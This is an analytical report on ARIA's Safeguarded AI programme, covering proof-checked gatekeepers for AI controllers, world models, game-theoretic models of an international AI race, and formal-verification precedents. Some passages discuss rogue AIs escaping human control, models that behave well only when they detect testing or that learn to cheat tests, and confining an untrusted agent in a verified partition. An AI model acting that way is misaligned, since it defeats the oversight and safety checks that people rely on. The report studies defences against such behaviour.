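# How ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme expects to reduce global AI risk

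## What the programme claims, and how the claim changed

Safeguarded AI is a £59m research programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body that funds speculative science and engineering. It aims to let society use powerful AI where mistakes are dangerous, such as in electricity grids or clinical trials, without anyone having to trust the AI itself. Under its approach, an AI system may act only after a small, trusted program has checked a mathematical proof that the system will stay within agreed limits on harm. ARIA launched the programme in April 2024 and compared its intended guarantees with the safety standards of nuclear power and passenger aviation, according to The Next Web's *‘British DARPA’ to build AI gatekeepers for ‘quantitative safety guarantees’* (2024). Work began in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027.

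The case for the programme rests on two theses, both titled *Safeguarded AI*. David "davidad" Dalrymple wrote the first (2024) and Nora Ammann wrote the second (May 2026). Each contains a theory of change, meaning the steps by which the work should affect the world. The two theories begin with similar steps and then diverge.

Dalrymple, a software engineer who led the programme for almost three years, focused on catastrophic risk. He starts from a 2023 statement in which leading researchers and company heads ranked the risk of human extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and he worries especially about "rogue AIs", systems that escape human control and do damage. Ammann, who succeeded him, puts more weight on the risk of a society that cannot check what its AI systems produce. Such a society suffers attacks it could have prevented and misses out on useful applications because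 people don't trust them enough to use them.

### The gatekeeper, step by step

Dalrymple's proposal centres on a gatekeeper, which is more a workflow than a single machine. He gives balancing an electricity grid as one example, and his general scheme would apply to a grid controller roughly as follows.

Work starts with a world model, a mathematical description of the surroundings the controller will act in. Engineers write it with AI assistants of roughly human ability, which pull figures out of spreadsheets, technical drawings and scientific papers and propose additions. Human experts review every change, as programmers review each other's code. For a grid, the model would have to cover power stations, lines, batteries, demand, weather and the solar panels that households keep adding to their roofs. Some of these come with decent statistics, but for others nobody can defend any particular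 probability (economists call this Knightian uncertainty), so the model has to allow for everything within a range. Without a world model, engineers could only set rules for the controller's inputs and outputs, and such rules cannot capture whether a hospital loses power.

Next, the people with a stake in the grid settle what the controller must not cause. Their answer, in precise form, is the safety specification. Dalrymple wanted diverse groups to deliberate over acceptable risks and to make the go or no-go decision on each deployment. He gives a sample specification, which in slightly simplified notation reads:

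P over ω [ ∃v : Harmed(v) in WorldModel(AIController, ω) ∧ ¬Harmed(v) in WorldModel(DoNothing, ω) ] < 10⁻⁴

Here ω is one complete outcome of all the unknowns, such as the weather, the demand and which transformer fails. The world model runs twice on the same ω, once with the AI controller in charge and once with the AI doing nothing. The symbols ∃, ∧ and ¬ mean "there is", "and" and "not". So the formula covers the cases in which some person v is harmed but would not have been if the AI had done nothing, and it puts the probability of such a case below 1 in 10,000. Harm from a storm that would have cut off the hospital anyway does not count.

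Much depends on what "doing nothing" means. If it meant leaving the grid without any balancing, there would be blackouts in nearly every ω, and the controller could do almost anything and still be no worse. For a grid, it would have to mean something like leaving the present operators in charge.

One AI system then trains the controller, and another searches for a proof certificate, which is evidence that the controller meets its specification. If the search finds a situation in which the controller breaks the specification, that situation is added to the training examples. Dalrymple allows the AI at this stage to be far more capable than any human, because nothing it produces is accepted until it has passed the proof checker.

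If the checker rejects the certificate, the search resumes; otherwise, the operator may connect the controller to the grid. Once it is connected, monitors compare incoming measurements with the world model to detect when the real grid stops behaving like the modelled one. In one design that Dalrymple cites, a fast verifier also checks every action before it is taken. It allows the action only if it can establish in time that a simple backup controller could still bring the grid to a safe state afterwards. Otherwise, the backup takes over.

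### Proof and testing

AI companies mostly rely on tests. In an evaluation, testers put a finite set of questions to a model and estimate how often it misbehaves. In red-teaming, skilled people try to provoke the worst behaviour they can. Dalrymple accepts that both methods find real faults, but he objects when people conclude that a model is safe because the tests found none. Users will phrase requests in ways that no tester tried and build software that calls the model repeatedly, so the model will face vastly more conditions in real use than in testing.

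Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) make the same case in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* for guaranteed safe AI, a wider family of approaches that all combine a world model, a specification and a verifier. They point out that users got round ChatGPT's precautions within a day of its release, even though it had gone through months of detailed evaluation. They also warn that a system that can tell a test from real use might behave well only in the test.

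Dalrymple wants a statement that, for every condition in an infinite family, the probability of an unsafe course of events is at most p per cent. A proof can cover infinitely many cases at once, as a school proof about triangles covers all triangles, and no amount of sampling can do that. But the family exists only inside the world model, so a proof misses any case that nobody modelled. Proofs therefore improve on tests only where the modelling is good, and Dalrymple and colleagues recommend funding both side by side.

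### Trusting a proof without trusting its author

People can trust a proof written by an untrusted machine if they can check it, and checking a proof is easier than finding one. Dalrymple and colleagues compare a proof to a needle in a haystack, which is hard to find but easy to recognise. A proof checker can be as short as a few hundred lines of human-written code. People need to understand those lines, but they don't need to read the AI system or its proof.

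A barrier certificate, one of the kinds on Dalrymple's list, illustrates the asymmetry between finding a proof and checking it. It is a function that assigns a number to every state of the grid. The number must be zero or less in every permitted starting state, above zero in every unsafe state (such as when the frequency leaves its safe band), and never rise as the grid evolves under the controller. If all three conditions hold, the grid cannot get from a permitted start to an unsafe state, because the number would have to rise. Finding such a function for a large system may be beyond any human engineer. Checking that a proposed function meets the conditions is much easier, and the result is the same whether the function came from an expert, a neural network or a saboteur. In a probabilistic version, the number must not rise on average, and the certificate gives an upper limit on the probability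 of harm, which is the form that the sample specification requires.

The same asymmetry deals with the best-known weakness of language models, which is that they make things up. As the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann argues in *Prediction* (2025), it does not matter if a model writes nonsense in a proof, because the checker will reject it and the model will have to try again. Dalrymple also saw a use for the checker in training, because a model rewarded for passing tests can learn to cheat them, while a checker that requires correctness in all cases is much harder to fool.

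### What people must still trust

The checker determines only whether the proof follows from the stated assumptions. People must still trust everything else.

The world model heads that list. Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for how much a flawed model can weaken the guarantee. If the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, a controller with a perfect proof over n steps will meet its specification in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. A grid controller that acts once a minute takes 525,600 steps a year. If its model errs once in a million steps, the guarantee for the year falls to about 59%. Keeping it at 99.99% would require a model that errs no more than about once in five billion steps. Most errors would do no harm, so the true figure should be better than this floor, but the exercise shows that the world model is the weak point, because a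 bound of 1 in 10,000 means little if the model behind it is less reliable than that.

The specification can also be incomplete, and a checker will certify a controller against a rule that leaves out something people care about. Outside critics have stressed both this problem and the difficulty with the world model. The checker must be sound too, though it is small enough for people to verify by hand. Hardware is another risk. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the chips underneath. Ammann adds that someone who receives a proof needs good reason to think it concerns the system actually running.

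She also qualifies the programme's central promise by admitting that the "trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions" as proof-writing scales up, and that how much people can gain from AI in this work "still depends on how aligned and reliable these systems are". AI assistants help to write the world models and specifications as well as the proofs, and no checker can catch a subtle omission in an assumption. Only human auditors can, and they will be auditing the work of systems much faster than themselves. Ammann lists it as an open question whether the programme should assume that the most advanced models remain reasonably steerable through 2030. The gatekeeper therefore removes the need to trust the AI that writes the proof, but only reduces the need to trust the AI that helps to frame the problem, by an amount that depends on the auditors.

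### The 2024 chain

A safe grid controller makes one grid safer. Dalrymple needed several more steps to argue that it would make the world safer, and he called the full argument his "most aspirational theory of change".

The first step is to build tools: a common language for world models and specifications, a checker, and AI systems specially trained to build models, search for proofs and make controllers suited to proof. ARIA's researchers would then use these tools to demonstrate a safeguarded system in at least one narrow field. The system would have to beat existing operations on both performance and robustness, in a setting where full deployment was estimated to be worth billions of pounds. The economic value mattered because Dalrymple expected sceptics to grant that such systems were possible but reply that the economy would adopt ordinary AI instead.

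The demonstration would lead to a global scientific consensus that humanity could restrict its most advanced AI to systems with quantitative safety guarantees. Researchers would also agree that such systems could in time defend humanity against rogue AIs well enough to bring the risk down to an acceptable level, that reaching this point would take less than 15 years, and that the restricted systems would meanwhile yield more than 5% of the value of unrestricted AI.

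Given that consensus, rival states and companies would find it in their own interest to agree to hold back, and Dalrymple offers a game-theoretic model of this step. Proof certificates would also help here, because each party can check the others' certificates without trusting the others. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that nuclear treaties have depended on the same kind of low-trust verification. While the agreement held, safeguarded systems would strengthen society's defences until rogue AI was no longer an unacceptable danger. It would be safe to fully unleash superhuman AI agents only after that.

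Most of the reduction in global risk depends on the last two links, agreement and defence. Dalrymple thought that success with any of the programme's three planned demonstrations (of the tools, of AI's ability to use them, and of an application) would be valuable in itself, and it would be for grid operators. Even so, a demonstration is a long way from consensus. A controller that balances a grid within proven limits is good evidence that the method works on grids, but much weaker evidence that the method could hold off a hostile system more intelligent than its makers.

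Dalrymple expected the plan's machine-learning work to make AI accidents rarer but misuse substantially easier, because a method for building AI that reliably obeys any specification could also be used with a harmful one. He therefore wanted the work done in secret, inside one institution with strong security and a board whose sole mission was to ensure that the benefits to humanity exceeded the risks.

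### The change of course

That institution was never created. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page of funded projects, ARIA planned to award £18m to a single non-profit, after a first phase in which up to five teams would spend three and a half months preparing full proposals. ARIA cancelled the award in November 2025, shortly before applications closed.

Dalrymple gave his reasons in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview of 28 November. Each leading model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than he had expected, and measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests AI capabilities, were consistent with this. He now expected general-purpose models to develop "by default" many of the abilities that the award was meant to create. He had already thought it more likely than not that no team would win, and a colleague's suggestion to stop at once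 convinced him. The £18m, nearly a third of the programme's budget, went towards a larger effort on the tools.

The expectation has held up well for software. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* described how Claude, the company's general model, had proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The result has less bearing on the world models and controllers for physical systems that the cancelled award was also meant to cover, because a software library includes neither a physical environment nor a neural controller. Dalrymple had also wanted proof-writing abilities to develop under a board with a public mission, but they are developing in commercial products.

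In early 2026, ARIA made a second cut. It dropped the call for proposals for a larger second phase that was to follow its early studies of physical infrastructure and supply chains, though existing projects could run to their end. *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's public page, explains that a basic assumption of the 2024 argument had failed. The infrastructure projects were supposed to demonstrate a way of deploying AI that carried far less risk than a general-purpose chat service. But ARIA said progress had falsified the hypothesis that high-risk dual-use AI (AI that serves harmful ends as readily as useful ones) might not become openly available.

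ARIA does not spell out why this matters so much, but the logic is fairly plain. A gatekeeper restrains only the AI behind it. If the most dangerous models were to stay unavailable until someone had built a safe way to use them, then building that safe way was the most important step in reducing the risk. Once anyone can reach a capable general model through an ordinary interface, a safe grid controller does not stop an attacker from using such a model against the grid, but making the grid harder to attack does help.

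Ammann took over as director at about this time, and Dalrymple became a technical adviser. ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026) presents the handover as normal for an agency whose directors typically serve three years, with a possible two-year extension. Ammann had helped to run the programme since before its launch. Her thesis, which followed in May, gives two reasons for the programme's change of direction: AI had advanced faster than expected, and timely international consensus on gatekeepers had become less likely.

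### The 2026 chain

Ammann's starting point is that AI agents write software much faster than people can verify it, and she expects this problem to spread through science, engineering and decision-making. The programme's answer is an open-source toolkit with which large numbers of AI agents can model systems and prove things about them, while a small human team sets the specifications and audits the assumptions. The first applications are in cybersecurity. If proofs become easy to produce, people can rebuild the software and hardware that society most depends on to a standard that attackers, human or artificial, will find hard to defeat. Physical infrastructure comes later, as the tools mature. The programme ultimately aims for societal resilience, the ability to withstand attacks and failures, and for safe use of AI in fields where people do not yet trust it enough to use it.

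The programme's first thesis already counted on resilience as the final defence against rogue AI. Ammann removed the long intermediate period during which rivals would hold back. The new chain is less ambitious and has fewer ways to fail. A verified component protects its users whether or not governments sign an agreement, but nothing in the chain restrains a developer who builds a dangerous system.

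Ammann expects the work to reach the world by three routes. Direct impact comes from the verified systems that ARIA pays for, which users can compare with what they had before. This is the easiest impact to measure before the funding ends in 2027. Ecosystem impact comes from researchers, start-ups and AI companies using the free toolkit to build things that ARIA never funded. Ammann expects the most consequential applications to come this way, after the programme has ended, so the toolkit's upkeep matters, and she lists its maintenance and governance among her unsolved problems. Discursive impact comes from working examples that change what people in AI safety, engineering, regulation and standards bodies believe is achievable. She expects it to build slowly. The 2024 chain required such a shift before rivals could agree to anything, but in the 2026 chain the other two routes can work without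 it.

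## The game model behind international coordination

Dalrymple expected rivals to hold back from unrestricted superhuman AI once they accepted that the safe path would take less than 15 years and yield more than 5% of unconstrained AI's value in the meantime. He backed this claim with a small game-theoretic model in an appendix to his thesis. This is the only step he quantified in his argument that a successful demonstration would lead to a safer world, so it is the easiest to test.

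A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices from which no player can gain by changing only their own. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect even though both would prefer mutual cooperation. In a Stag Hunt, each player does better by cooperating if the other cooperates and by defecting if the other defects, and both prefer mutual cooperation to any other outcome.

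Dalrymple wanted to turn the AI race into a Stag Hunt. His chart placed the perceptions of the time (30 years of research and 3% of the value) in Deadlock, a game where both players prefer a race to mutual restraint. A successful programme would shift perceptions to 13 years and 6%, in the Stag Hunt region. He expected the actual figures to be better still, at ten years and roughly 17%.

### From assumptions to payoffs

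Two identical players each choose once between two designs. "Safe" means using superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees until the acute danger has passed. "Mainstream" means building it without that restriction. Dalrymple scores outcomes from 0, for an accident, to 1, for winning the race with mainstream AI and having no accident. His other assumptions are:

- Mainstream AI causes an accident with a probability of 50%, and safe AI with a probability of 0.6%. Only the winner's design counts.
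- Players with the same design each win half the time. A safe player beats a mainstream one 5% of the time.
- A player who loses to mainstream AI keeps 10% of the winner's value. A player who loses to safe AI keeps 99%, because Dalrymple envisages safe AI as a multilateral effort whose members share the benefits.

The safe path also costs money. For its first T years it yields only a fraction α0 of what mainstream AI would earn, and afterwards it yields the full amount. Dalrymple discounts the future at 5.33% a year, the main US interest rate when he wrote, so a pound next year is worth γ = 1/1.0533 of a pound today. At that rate, the first T years hold a share 1 − γᵀ of all future value and the later years hold γᵀ. As a fraction of the mainstream path, the safe path is therefore worth:

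α = α0(1 − γᵀ) + γᵀ

With T = 10 and α0 = 16.9%, γᵀ is 0.595 and α is 0.169 × 0.405 + 0.595, or about 0.66. The 0.595 term, which covers the years after the restriction ends, makes up about nine-tenths of α.

The four payoffs are averages over who wins and whether there is an accident:

- **Both safe:** the winner gets 0.663 and the loser 99% of that. Averaging the two and allowing for a 0.6% accident risk gives 0.66.
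- **Both mainstream:** the winner gets 1 and the loser 0.1, for an average of 0.55. A 50% accident risk halves it to 0.28.
- **Mainstream against safe:** the mainstream player wins 95% of the time and then has an even chance of an accident, which contributes 0.475. The 5% of cases in which the safe rival wins add 0.03, for a total of 0.51.
- **Safe against mainstream:** a rare win contributes 0.03. In the other 95% of cases, the player has an even chance of keeping a tenth of the value, which adds just under 0.05. The total is 0.08.

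| A player's payoff | Rival chooses safe | Rival chooses mainstream |
|---|---|---|
| **Player chooses safe** | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| **Player chooses mainstream** | 0.51 | 0.28 |

If both players have chosen safe, switching alone would cut a player's payoff from 0.66 to 0.51. If both have chosen mainstream, switching alone would cut it from 0.28 to 0.08. Neither player gains by switching alone in either case, so both outcomes are equilibria. Switching together from mainstream to safe would more than double their payoffs, but nothing in the model makes them do it. Dalrymple likewise says only that the new equilibrium would be "enabling players to agree", not that they will agree.

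### How sure a player must be

Which equilibrium the players reach depends on what each expects of the other. The figures below are this author's own calculations with Dalrymple's formulas and do not appear in his thesis. If a player thinks the rival will choose safe with probability p, choosing safe pays when

0.656p + 0.080(1 − p) > 0.508p + 0.275(1 − p)

which requires p to be above about 57%. Other combinations of time and income give different results:

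| Length of safe path | Interim income (α0) | Game | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 16.9% | Stag Hunt | 57% |
| 10 years | none | Stag Hunt | 70% |
| 13 years | 6% | Stag Hunt | 87% |
| 15 years | 5% | Prisoner's Dilemma | no level is enough |
| 30 years | 3% | Deadlock | no level is enough |

With a ten-year path, the safe equilibrium holds even if safe AI earns nothing in the meantime. Economic value matters in the model mainly because it lowers the confidence that each player needs, from 70% to 57%. This helps, but economic value matters less than the length of the path, and less than the programme's emphasis on billion-pound applications would suggest.

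The stated limits of 15 years and 5% are slightly inconsistent. An income of 5% requires a path shorter than about 14.2 years, and a 15-year path requires an income of about 8.6%. Nobody knows either quantity well enough for that gap to matter much. The 13-year row is more troubling. It represents what Dalrymple hoped people would believe after a successful programme, and governments with those beliefs would still need to be 87% sure of their rival before signing.

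Katzke and Futerman (2024) reach a similar conclusion by a different argument in *The Manhattan Trap*, which calls the race a trust dilemma. They argue that the assumptions that might lead the United States to race, that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states put survival first, also imply that a race raises the danger of war between great powers and of losing control of the AI. Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum add in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that racing makes opponents more likely to race too. This effect is especially damaging in a Stag Hunt, because a government that announces a race lowers its rival's confidence, possibly below the threshold for cooperation.

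### How dangerous the players think mainstream AI is

Dalrymple calls his assumed 50% accident risk "minimally confident". He defends it with a mathematical argument, rather than evidence, that one half is the least committal probability for an outcome that is either good or bad. The result depends heavily on this figure. With the ten-year path, the game becomes a Prisoner's Dilemma once the accident risk falls below about 34%, because the temptation to defect then exceeds the reward for mutual safety. At the 13-year point, the threshold is about 47%, just below the assumed 50%.

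Many experts would put the risk lower. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses 15% for a race to superintelligence. The figure comes from surveys in which between 38% and 51% of researchers saw at least a 10% chance of a disaster on the scale of human extinction or permanent loss of control. At 15%, the players in Dalrymple's model are in a Prisoner's Dilemma. The model also awkwardly implies that ordinary AI companies make an agreement harder to sustain when they make their systems safer.

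Patience has a strong effect in the other direction. If the players discount the future at 1% a year, a rate that Dalrymple also tried, the ten-year path is worth 92% of the mainstream one, and the Prisoner's Dilemma appears only when the accident risk is below about 9%. A government that plans for future generations could therefore accept a deal that an investor comparing returns with current interest rates would refuse.

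How bad an accident would be matters just as much. The LessWrong essay *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* applies a simple rule to the choice between building superintelligence and pausing. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium at an accident risk of 10%. If it is 99 times as bad, a risk of 1% is enough. The same rule explains Dalrymple's 34%. Compared with the 0.66 payoff from mutual safety, a player gains 0.34 by winning with mainstream AI and loses 0.66 in an accident, so he in effect treats an accident as only about twice as bad as winning is good. That is a mild view of an event that could include extinction, and a harsher one would make the safe equilibrium much easier to sustain.

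Roussel and colleagues allow catastrophe to be worse than victory is good, and they find that a moratorium is possible even at their 15% risk. For two equal rivals in a winner-takes-all race, with little uncertainty about how capability translates into victory, a mutual pause becomes an equilibrium under their formulas once catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Racing also remains an equilibrium until the ratio reaches about 8.9. (Both thresholds are again this author's calculations.) Some of the paper's authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, but the result follows from stated payoffs that anyone can vary. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, likewise finds that adding cumulative existential risk to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

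Rivals also have to agree about the danger. If one player puts the accident risk at 50% and the other at 15%, the second will choose mainstream AI whatever the first does. Knowing this, the first should choose it too, because its payoff is then 0.28 instead of 0.08. Dalrymple's theory therefore needs a global consensus, not just a national one. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) of RAND, an American policy research organisation, reach much the same conclusion from a two-country model in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. They expect incentives to favour acceleration until coordination rests on common knowledge of the global risks, meaning that each side knows the risks and knows that the other does. Their model assumes that both countries start with identical beliefs, so it doesn't explain how rivals would come to share them.

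A demonstration on an electricity grid could do little to create that shared belief. It would show that safe AI is feasible and profitable, which is relevant to T and α0. But it would provide almost no information about whether mainstream AI is dangerous, and the model is at least as sensitive to that as to T and α0.

### Unequal rivals, relative power and hidden progress

Dalrymple assumes that the players are equals and that each cares only about its own payoff. Neither assumption fits the United States and China very well. Roussel and colleagues find that a large lead can produce what they call Subversion, in which the leader pauses for fear of catastrophe while the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake. An agreement would then have to offer the laggard a further incentive to pause.

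Dalrymple's version assumes that the loser on the safe path keeps 99% of the value, which removes most of the reason to care who comes first. If the loser kept less than about 49%, the safe equilibrium would disappear even with a ten-year path and a 50% accident risk. A proof certificate can limit the harm an AI system does, but making the winner share the proceeds would take a treaty or a jointly owned institution, and Dalrymple put no funding into arranging either.

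States may also care about their lead for its own sake. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models this by scoring each state on its own capability minus a multiple of its rival's. Any state that slows down alone then loses security, which creates a Prisoner's Dilemma. This result largely follows from the scoring rule, which has no term for catastrophe. But the model still shows a weakness in Dalrymple's payoffs, because two governments that each gain 0.66 from mutual safety may not be satisfied if each wants to be ahead.

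The model also assumes that developers choose once and simultaneously, whereas real developers can watch each other and respond. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose their speed at every moment while safety research advances at a steady rate. Disaster becomes possible when the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety, and the risk grows with the gap. The paper compares two strategies, racing and "pacing". Only racing is an equilibrium when the hazard is low, both are at intermediate levels, and only pacing is at high levels. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

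This richer model supports Dalrymple on several points. Greater danger, greater patience and faster progress in safety all favour restraint, and the last of these gives research like ARIA's a direct role. But the racing equilibrium remains even when safety research moves almost as fast as capabilities. Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities until they deploy them, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival responds.

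*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of people repeatedly chose between safe development, which advanced them by one step a round, and unsafe development, which advanced them by 1.5 steps and had a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds, and the player who got further won a prize. Falling behind made players more likely to choose unsafe development. The risk of a setback in this game fell on individual players who won or tied, whereas a loss of control over AI would hurt both sides, so the experiment probably understates the reasons for restraint. Still, it suggests that an agreement that holds between equals could become harder to maintain as soon as one side falls behind.

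There are also more than two players. Roussel and colleagues expect additional players to narrow the conditions under which a moratorium is possible. As a rough illustration, suppose that one defector is enough to spoil the agreement and that the players decide independently. A player who needs 57% confidence that everyone else will comply must then be about 75% sure of each rival if there are two, or about 89% sure of each if there are five.

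### Checking on a rival

Players can gain confidence in each other through inspection as well as trust. Even in a Prisoner's Dilemma, an agreement can hold if cheats are likely enough to be caught in time. Suppose that both players put the accident risk of mainstream AI at 15% and that a player who catches a cheat immediately joins the race on equal terms. By this report's calculation, a 49% chance of detection would deter cheating on the ten-year path. Good verification could therefore support an agreement even between players who are fairly sceptical about the danger.

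Dalrymple wanted the programme's modelling and proof-checking tools to be open source, with permissive licences and no patents unless the holder pledged not to use them aggressively. He wanted this because the tools could become the platform for a "global assurance mechanism", through which rivals would check certificates from each other's AI systems against internationally agreed norms. With an open checker, neither side would have to rely on the other's software. Norms could also develop from this practice before any treaty, much as engineers adopt a common file format because everyone else can read it.

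However, a certificate covers only the system that a state chooses to present. The state could submit a safe grid controller for inspection and train an unrestricted model somewhere else. To catch that, inspectors need evidence about chips, data centres and people, which ARIA's tools were not meant to provide. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) surveys six layers of such evidence, including methods to account for how developers use their computing power, to find hidden backdoors in hardware and to protect whistleblowers from their own governments. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that states might spend billions of dollars on defeating verification.

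Secrecy is a related obstacle, because a useful certificate might reveal how a rival's power grid or best model works. Ammann wants certificates that outsiders can check without seeing sensitive details, and points to zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique for showing that a statement is true without disclosing why. She had already argued for privacy-preserving checks built into AI hardware in *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* (Ammann, 2025), which she wrote in a personal capacity. These checks could help tie a certificate to the machine that is actually running, which a proof alone cannot do.

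The programme's diplomatic work was more modest than its theory. Dalrymple planned joint workshops, research visits, working groups and information-sharing, particularly with countries exempt from ATAS, Britain's security clearance scheme for foreign researchers in sensitive fields. The exempt countries include the United States but not China. These exchanges could build consensus among allies, but the game model is about relations between rivals.

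### What remains after the retreat from consensus

The model helps show what Ammann gained and gave up by turning to societal resilience when she judged timely consensus less likely. Suppose better defences cut the accident risk of mainstream AI from 50% to 30%. The payoff from an uncontrolled race rises from 0.28 to 0.39, so everyone is better off without any agreement. But the game is now a Prisoner's Dilemma, and the 0.66 payoff from mutual safety is harder to reach. The trade is still a good one for someone who already expects no agreement.

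Interest in restraint has grown since Ammann wrote. As Fudenberg and Koh recount, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September 2026 for slowing frontier AI development so that safety research could catch up, and the heads of several rival American companies soon voiced support. More than 1,300 computer scientists urged the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools for such a slowdown. This is some evidence that Ammann's judgement may prove too pessimistic about restraint in general. It is much weaker evidence for the 2024 theory, because American companies' support for a slower pace is neither an international agreement nor a consensus that gatekeepers are the way to achieve one.

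Dalrymple argues that restraint is in rivals' interest if they believe that mainstream AI is dangerous enough, that the safe path is short and that the other side will comply. Several independent models now support some version of that claim. His account of how the programme would create those beliefs has held up less well, because a demonstration addresses only some of them and each additional developer of powerful AI is another player that an agreement would have to cover.

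The open tools would also be useful without a treaty, though their first use would be different. A certificate that rivals could have exchanged can also let a regulator accept a supplier's safety case, or let one engineering team build on another's component. Working examples could also influence standards bodies, as Ammann hopes. If one of these bodies required proofs for the software in power stations, companies that wanted to sell such software would have to supply them, whatever their governments had agreed about superintelligence.

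## What built systems and funded projects show

Under both of the programme's theories of change, a system can affect the risk from AI only after somebody has built it, proved something useful about it, shown that it works in practice and persuaded others to adopt it. The longest record on these steps comes from an American military programme that ended before language models could write proofs for real software.

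### The helicopter precedent

From 2012 to 2017, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency and the model for ARIA, ran High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) to find out whether formal verification could keep hackers out of vehicles. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes the design and results. The paper is an insiders' account, and Kathleen Fisher now heads ARIA, but DARPA set its engineers a hard test.

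It began with a baseline test in which a red team of professional attackers had six weeks with the vehicles, their documents and their source code. The team found serious weaknesses in every vehicle. For example, they could take over a quadcopter in flight and crash its operator's computer. Engineers then rebuilt the software in three 18-month phases, with further attacks along the way.

In the first phase, the engineers gave the quadcopter about 80,000 lines of high-assurance code and proved that it would drop any message that was malformed or lacked the right credentials. The red team spent six weeks trying to disrupt the quadcopter wirelessly and failed.

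In the second, harder phase, engineers left some ordinary Linux software on board next to the verified communications code, because they can rarely replace all the software in a real system. They separated the two with seL4, a verified microkernel (the innermost part of an operating system, which controls what every other program can reach). DARPA then gave the red team full control of the Linux side. During a flight, the attackers destroyed the vision software there but could not get out of their partition or disturb the flying. Boeing put a similar design into the Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter with room for two pilots, and the safety pilot on its test flight noticed no difference in handling.

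The partition test is the most useful result for AI risk. An untrusted AI agent inside a verified partition would be in much the same position as the red team, able to do anything on its own side but unable to reach the other. The comparison no longer holds once people give the agent an email account or act on its advice, because a partition blocks only routes through the software.

HACMS also had limits, since the red team had no physical access to the vehicles, DARPA assumed that the hardware worked correctly, and a jammer could still stop messages from reaching the quadcopter. The verified flight software was conventional code, so nobody had to prove anything about a neural network or estimate the probability of harm. In the third phase, engineers added the nearest thing to Dalrymple's gatekeeper, a verified monitor that overrides the other software to keep the vehicle inside a permitted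 area. The monitor worked even when a disloyal mechanic had loaded malware, but a permitted area is about the easiest safety specification to write.

The programme did less well at spreading its methods. DARPA hoped that military buyers would start to demand proofs, and that contractors would then use their new skills on civilian products such as pacemakers. In February 2025, years after a successful demonstration with a helicopter, the agency was still pushing for wider military adoption of its tools, according to Albon (2025) in *DARPA touts ‘formal methods’ for nipping cyber disasters in the bud*. Ammann (2026), in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, concedes that formal methods remain "a specialist's instrument". This is a bad sign for the 2024 chain, in which a demonstration was supposed to change minds across the world.

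### What proofs cost by hand

The labour that verification requires explains much of the delay. ARIA puts the verification of seL4 at about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code, or some 340 lines per person per year. It gives six person-years and roughly 100,000 lines of proof for CompCert, a compiler proven to turn source code into machine instructions that do what the source code says. Fisher and colleagues give lower figures of 13 person-years for seL4, plus nine for tools, and three for CompCert. Even at their seL4 rate, verifying a program of a million lines would take more than a thousand person-years. They also cite a 2006 estimate that the world had fewer than 5,000 experts in formal methods.

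They give two reasons why seL4 took so much more work than CompCert. A correct microkernel takes far longer to describe than a correct compiler, which needs only a sentence. Its parts also depend on each other, so engineers can't split the proof into independent stages as they can for a compiler. Using AI to write proofs faster does little to make the description easier.

### What AI has changed

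In 2025, Bursuc and colleagues tested whether off-the-shelf language models could write code and prove that it met a formal specification, using 12,504 specifications. ARIA reports that the models succeeded on 82% of tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus (a tool for the Rust language) and 27% in Lean. Lean requires the author to supply more of the proof than Dafny and Verus, which leave much of it to automatic solvers. These scores are now mainly a baseline, because within about a year AI was writing proofs for software that people use.

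An early case was zlib, a compression library found in virtually every computer. Ammann recounts how the Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean, used a general-purpose AI to translate zlib into Lean and prove that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original data. This protects few people so far, because the proof applies to the translation and not to the version already in use. The theorem also covers only files that the compressor produced, and an attacker would send a file that the compressor would never produce.

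In a second case, Ilya Sergey, a computer scientist in Singapore, used Claude to help verify the borrow checker of Move, a language for financial contracts. The borrow checker rejects programs that might misuse memory. According to the Lean FRO (2026), the work came to 39,000 lines and took 27 working days, against an estimated five to six months without AI. Claude made the work about four times faster by repairing proofs and handling routine cases, but new proof strategies still needed human insight.

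By November 2026, AI agents were doing much more of the verification work. Google DeepMind used a system called AlphaProof Code to verify the core cryptographic protections of the messaging service Signal, down to the machine instructions. *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) reports a proof of more than three million lines, while EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) reports about 6.5 million lines and says the whole project took four weeks. As a check, the researchers put two old bugs back into test versions, and the agents proved that each one broke a security theorem.

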